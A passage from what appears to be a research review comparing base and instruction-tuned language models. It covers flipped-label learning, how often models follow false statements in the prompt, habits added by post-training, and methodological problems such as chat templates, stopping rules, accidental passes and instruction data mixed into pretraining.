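A different kind of tuning can restore a model's ability to follow flipped labels in a prompt. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further trained Flan-PaLM models on 22 datasets, replacing the usual labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters. The models could do these tasks only by learning from the examples in each prompt. None of the training data had flipped labels.

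The researchers then tested the models on new datasets with flipped labels, this time counting the flipped answer as correct. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points at 8B, 33.7 at 62B and 34.0 at 540B. This returned the models to about the level of the original base models or slightly above, but the average was still close to chance. The number of parameters hadn't changed, so the instruction-tuned models' failure to flip labels must have come largely from their training. On tasks with ordinary labels, the 8B model lost 6 to 7 points, while the larger models improved slightly.

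### Flipped labels on newer models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. He concludes that none of them can override the meaning of a label, because their "semantic override rate" was zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model.

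His accuracy scores are more useful. The table shows them for the matched pair of Llama 3.1 8B models on tasks with two labels, after eight flipped examples. Lower scores mean the model followed the examples more often.

| Dataset | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 37.4 | 47.4 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 34.6 | 53.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 60.1 | 71.6 |
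| MRPC (paraphrases) | 54.4 | 44.7 |

The base model followed the flipped labels more often on four of the five datasets, which agrees with the PaLM results. It also scored well below chance on three of them, so even an 8B base model can partly flip its labels. Size had no consistent effect among the Gemma 3 instruct models. On SST-2, the 1B, 4B and 12B versions scored 66.9, 81.6 and 63.0.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) likewise found that models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters could learn flipped labels from examples. The number of examples also matters. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more examples to learn flipped labels than to adopt a persona. The size at which base models start to learn flipped labels therefore isn't fixed, and it is probably lower for current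 models than the older experiments suggested.

Krishna Kumar's prompts told the model to classify the sentiment of a review as positive or negative, then gave examples with the labels reversed. An instruct model that labelled the review correctly was following the written instruction but not the examples, so it is unclear whether that counts as compliance. Some of the difference between the base and instruct models may come from how they resolve this contradiction.

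### False statements in the prompt

Related experiments put a false statement in the prompt and check whether the model's answer follows it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) wrote 65,778 such statements by expressing 3,462 false claims in 19 ways. For example, one prompt states that London is the capital of France, and another states that the speaker's brother believes this.

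After each statement, they asked whether the false claim was true and, separately, whether the real fact was. An answer pair counted as following the context (C) if it accepted the claim and rejected the fact, and as following memory (M) if it did the reverse. The context-following rate is

C / (C + M)

The rate leaves out inconsistent answers. The researchers also tested each model only on facts it got right without the statement. Otherwise, a small model could appear to follow the prompt simply because it didn't know the fact that the prompt contradicted. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), for example, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any of the books tested.

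Most base models followed the statements at least as often as their instruct versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, with the instruct version following them 18.1% more. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the statements less often than smaller ones, but the rate for Qwen3 instruct models stayed high and fairly stable across sizes. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger prior beliefs because they store more knowledge. That fits the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 results but not the Qwen3 instruct results.

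How convincing the statement is can matter a lot. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) gave three matched pairs of models the same false facts, either as one short sentence or within a longer, coherent passage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed the false fact.

| Model | Sentence, base | Sentence, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
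|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The instruct models rejected the short sentence much more often but still usually accepted the passage, so they hadn't lost the ability to use information in the prompt. Pandere and colleagues also found that largely the same attention heads controlled the choice in the base and instruct models. Instruction tuning seems to have changed how strongly these heads affect the answer.

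The timing of this change suggests that it isn't simply a result of learning to follow instructions. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that models' reliance on the prompt rose early in instruction tuning, then fell as tuning continued, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The chat template may also play a part. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models became worse at using information from the prompt when the template was applied.

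Following context and obeying a constraint are different abilities. "The capital of France is London" is a claim, so a model that answers "Paris" has not disobeyed an instruction, and a lower context-following rate can mean better judgement. A Memo Trap prompt that asks for a saying ending in "heavy" is a clear request that doesn't conflict with any fact, so a lower score on that test means worse compliance.

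Training can even make a model more faithful to a given text but worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, on tasks that required it to rely on a given text. Its answers became more faithful to the text, but its instruction-following scores dropped by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained part of the drop, but the drop was still considerable among answers of similar length. So the finding that base models often follow false statements in the prompt more than instruct models do doesn't contradict the evidence that post-training improves compliance with instructions.

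### Habits that come from post-training

Post-training also creates habits that can conflict with a prompt. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on requests that go against the usual style of fine-tuning data, such as writing code without comments, giving deliberately wrong answers, or offering detailed advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. A language model judges the 1,012 responses. The table gives the overall English scores and total parameter counts of four Qwen3 models.

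| Version | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 30.43 | 40.28 |
| Thinking | 49.21 | 54.22 |

The larger model did better in both versions, but reasoning before answering made more difference than size. The thinking models' advantage depended on the request. At 235B, the thinking version scored 58.42 when asked for deliberately wrong answers, against 21.86 for the instruct version, but the instruct version scored higher when asked to leave out comments, with 85.37 against 79.67. Reasoning can also lead a model back to a familiar problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models that ignored an unusual condition in a problem and solved the standard version instead.

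*Inverse IFEval* attributes these failures to supervised fine-tuning, but it didn't test any base models. Some of the habits, such as answering factual questions correctly, could also come from pretraining. Testing the base version of each model with a suitable few-shot prompt would help show which habits post-training added.

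## Scoring and training-data problems in base model comparisons

Testing more base models would help only if their scores were comparable with tuned models' scores and the base models had no earlier training in following instructions. Often neither condition holds. Poor scoring can make a base model look worse than it is, which exaggerates the effect of post-training. Instruction data in pretraining usually makes the effect of post-training look smaller, because the base model has already had some of the training that post-training is supposed to add.

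### Chat templates

Tuned models are trained with a chat template and base models usually aren't, so no single prompt format suits both. Pyatkin and colleagues left the base models' starting IFEval scores blank in their RLVR experiments, saying that models without a chat template can't be evaluated. The Open LLM Leaderboard did publish IFEval scores for base models, including the 38.24 for Qwen2-72B.

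Leaving out the base model scores is cautious, but it removes the baseline. Llama 3.1 8B reached 88.2 on IFEval after RLVR, and we can't tell how many of those points the training added. Scoring the base model with a plain-text prompt would have been imperfect but useful.

The chat template alone can change a score as much as post-training does. Pinier and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on their pattern-completion task with and without its template. The template raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.0% on patterns of English words, and from 33.5% to 80.5% on patterns of punctuation-like symbols.

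On symbol patterns, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B scored between 18.5% and 33.0%. The tuned model scored barely higher than the best of these results without its template, but at least 47 points higher with it. The comparison is inexact because the tuned model is Llama 3.3, but a plain-text test could clearly hide most of what post-training adds. The 3B Llama model was also tested with plain text, so the missing template may partly explain the 11.5 points it seemed to lose in post-training.

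### Outputs that don't stop

Base models create a different problem when they keep writing. *No Second Run* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows some outputs from early trial runs in the development of 801-30B-A3B, a base model with 30 billion parameters. Given only a heading that announced a new example, the model wrote a series of nearly identical division problems. When asked to recommend a dinner, it switched to a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense and answered it.

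The experimenter has to decide where a base model's output ends. Generation can stop at an end-of-sequence token, at a fixed length, or at a chosen string such as "Question:". Suppose a base model writes a good 150-word answer that ends with the required sentence, then continues with unrelated text until it reaches a 2,000-word limit. The output meets the length and ending constraints only if the stop rule cuts it off where the answer ends.

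| Constraint | Cut after the answer | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| At most 200 words | pass | fail |
| At least 300 words | fail | pass |
| End with the required sentence | pass | fail |

Cutting the text is fair if the experiment tests whether the model can write a suitable answer. If it tests whether someone could use the output as it is, failing to stop should count as a failure. Either way, the experimenter should fix the rule before seeing the outputs and ideally report both scores.

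Leaving out runaway outputs can also distort a comparison. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) found that some models repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely when writing in Czech at a temperature of 0, and they omitted those models at that setting. That is reasonable in a study of writing style, but it would remove some of the worst failures from a study of compliance.

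### Constraints met by accident

An output can pass a check even when the model has ignored the request. Let f be the share of prompts on which a model acts on the request, c its compliance rate when it does, and a the rate at which other outputs pass by accident. The expected score is

fc + (1 − f)a

If a base model and its tuned version have the same c and a, the gap between their scores is

(f_tuned − f_base)(c − a)

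Accidental passes therefore shrink the gap. Suppose c is 80%, and the tuned model acts on every request while the base model acts on a quarter of them. With no accidental passes, they score 80% and 20%. If a is 20%, the base model's score rises to 35% and the gap falls from 60 to 45 percentage points.

The accidental pass rate on IFEval is probably not negligible, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues got scores as high as 26.6% from a network that started with random weights. But that network had been trained on constraint examples, so some of its passes may have been genuine. Checking each base model output against the constraints of a different, randomly chosen prompt would give a more direct estimate.

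### Reading the answer

When a study reads the answer from the model's next-token probabilities, the result depends on which tokens it considers. Pinier and colleagues considered the whole vocabulary. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict people's choices in games such as bargaining, and considered only the permitted answers:

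p(accept) = p("accept") / [p("accept") + p("reject")]

These two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to starting a new line, 30% to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong answers. It fails by the first method because a new line is the most probable token, but passes by the second, which compares only the four answers. The second method can't test a constraint like "reply only with yes or no" because it considers only those two replies.

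Small changes in the prompt can determine how much probability a base model gives to the permitted answers. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt with the start of a JSON object, so that the next token would naturally be a decision. Base models then gave about 90% of their probability to the permitted answers, compared with below 10% when the prompt had an unstructured ending. The researchers excluded any pair of models in which either averaged less than 80%. This makes sense for studying predictions, but in a study of compliance it would remove the failures that need to be counted.

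A demanding test format can also penalize weaker models more than stronger ones. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares easier and harder formats on pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 7B. For analogies, the model chose between answers in the easier format and produced its own in the harder one. For word prediction, the easier format measured a word's probability directly, while the harder one asked about the word in the prompt. In both cases, the easier format revealed the ability earlier in training, and the effect of the format changed significantly as training continued.

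All of those checkpoints have the same number of parameters. But if smaller models struggle with demanding formats in the same way, as the paper's title says, a harder test could create an apparent size effect. In a small example from Pinier and colleagues' study, the 8B base Llama model scored 91.5% and the 70B scored 90.0% when they could write the next word freely, but the 70B model led by 6 points when the prompt listed four options. With 200 items, though, a 6-point difference could be chance.

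One response is to try several formats and keep the best score. Cai and colleagues did this to track their model's progress, because the best format for a coding test changed during pretraining. They mostly used fixed settings in comparisons with other models, but they reported Gemma 4 26B's best score from several prompts because its results depended heavily on the wording.

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and a model that gets more attempts benefits more. It would be fairer to try the same set of prompts on every model, choose each model's best prompt using practice questions, and then test that prompt on new questions.

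### Controls for the prompt format

Shapira and colleagues used better controls than most studies. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, with plain text and with the post-trained model's chat template. A model won a comparison if its predictions correlated more closely with people's decisions.

| Base model's prompt | Post-trained model's prompt | Base wins per post-trained win |
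|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Chat template | 9.7 |
| Plain text | Plain text | 5.0 |
| Chat template | Chat template | 5.3 |

The first comparison gives each model its usual format, so it shows what people would get in practice. But it combines two effects. If S is a model's score in a given format, then

S(tuned, template) − S(base, plain) = [S(tuned, plain) − S(base, plain)] + [S(tuned, template) − S(tuned, plain)]

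The first bracket is the effect of post-training when the prompt stays the same, and the second is the effect of the template on the tuned model. Using plain text for both models removes the second effect but disadvantages the tuned model. Using the template for both may disadvantage the base model. If the same model wins all three comparisons, the format is unlikely to explain the result.

Base models won all three here, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the models' weights. The format may still have affected the size of the advantage, since the ratio fell by about half when both models got the same format. However, the exclusion rule may have left different pairs in each comparison.

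The results from the first round of each game support their conclusion. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. A general problem with the template should have hurt the post-trained models in the first round too.

The study measures how well models predict human behaviour, so it doesn't show that base models are better at following constraints. But the same three comparisons would work for IFEval, where they would show how much of a base model's low score comes from the format.

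Giving base and instruction-tuned models identical prompts isn't always the fairest way to compare them. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of a text written by a person and wanted them to continue in the same style. Base models continued the text from this prompt alone, but instruction-tuned models tended to answer questions in the text, summarize it or rate it, so they needed an extra instruction to continue it.

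### Instruction data in pretraining

Even a perfectly scored comparison can mislead if the base model has already been trained to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues write that instruction tuning during pretraining is becoming common, and cite *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024). Training on the test task means training a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses, even if the developers keep the benchmark's own questions out of the data. As the title suggests, this can distort test scores and claims about which abilities emerge only in large models.

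Olmo 3's developers included instructions and responses in the later part of its pretraining, and Cai and colleagues describe a similar mixture in more detail. In that mixture, after the first 7 trillion tokens, question-and-answer data made up 10% of the next 4.5 trillion, or about 450 billion tokens. Its share then rose to 32% for 100 billion tokens. In the final 200 billion, 11% was data aimed at particular abilities, including instruction following and long contexts.

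That 11% is about 22 billion tokens, more than three times the 6.33 billion that the same team later used for supervised fine-tuning. The category also contained other material, so we don't know how much of it was instruction data. But if only 1% was, the model was trained on about 220 million tokens of instruction data, nearly 300 times as many as in LIMA's tuning set. Cai and colleagues still call the model a base model, as most developers would.

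Data like this doesn't always make a model more likely to follow instructions. The researchers found that the strange reply to the dinner request came from a set of synthetic questions that their filters should have reduced. The model had learned to produce that kind of question, even when asked something else.

In general, though, instruction data in pretraining should make post-training look less important. It can also make size look more important if larger models learn more from the same data. The table adds a column to the invented scores from the beginning. Instruction data in pretraining has raised the base models' scores, while the tuned models' scores stay the same.

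| | Base, no instruction data | Base, with instruction data | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Large | 20 | 55 | 80 |

The effect of post-training falls from 40 points to 25 for the small model and from 60 to 25 for the large one. The size effect among base models rises from 10 points to 30, and the interaction disappears. Size now accounts for 55% of the total gap whichever cause we count first, whereas before it accounted for 14% or 43%, depending on the order. Someone who didn't know what was in the pretraining data would conclude that large base models naturally follow prompt constraints.

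The same mistake is possible when comparing old and new models. If newer base models were trained on more instruction data, they will seem to follow instructions better even if nothing else about them has improved.

### Finding a cleaner base model

One solution is to use older models. Milička and colleagues included OpenAI's davinci-002 because they couldn't rule out that the training data of newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, included other language models' outputs. They compare the model to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the supply. But an old model may differ from a current one in many other ways.

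Hewitt and colleagues included an early version of OLMo-7B because they couldn't be sure what was in Llama 2's pretraining data. Training on responses alone worked about equally well for both models, so the method doesn't depend on instruction data being deliberately added to pretraining. But OLMo had presumably still seen many questions and answers on ordinary web pages.

Another option is to use a checkpoint from before the developers added most of the instruction data. For most of their experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage. This works only if developers release intermediate checkpoints, and researchers also need to see the training data to know how much instruction data a checkpoint was trained on. Both are available for these models.

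Researchers can also give every base model the same post-training before comparing them. Cai and colleagues tuned six base models of 26 to 35 billion parameters on the same data, which included 331 million tokens of instruction-following examples. On strict IFEval, five of the six then scored between 85.5 and 89.3, while Gemma 4 26B scored 69.0. The models still differed in what they had learned before this tuning. Gemma may have scored low because it had seen less instruction data in pretraining, or because the tuning suited it badly.

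The amount of common tuning matters too. Cai and colleagues found that scores usually rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of tuning:

s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀)

Here N is the number of training steps, N₀ is the number at the first test, b is the fitted score at that point and k is the gain from ten times as much tuning. On a test of calling software functions, 801-30B-A3B scored 31.3 after 55 steps and Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.0. By step 3,485, 801-30B-A3B was ahead, with 48.7 to Qwen3-30B-A3B's 46.3. Anyone who planned to tune for longer but compared the models only after a little tuning would have picked the wrong one.

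Plotting IFEval scores in the same way could show whether the effect of instruction data in pretraining lasts through later tuning. If the data only gives a base model a head start, models trained with and without it should reach similar scores after enough tuning. If a gap remains, the data has probably taught the model something that later tuning doesn't teach.
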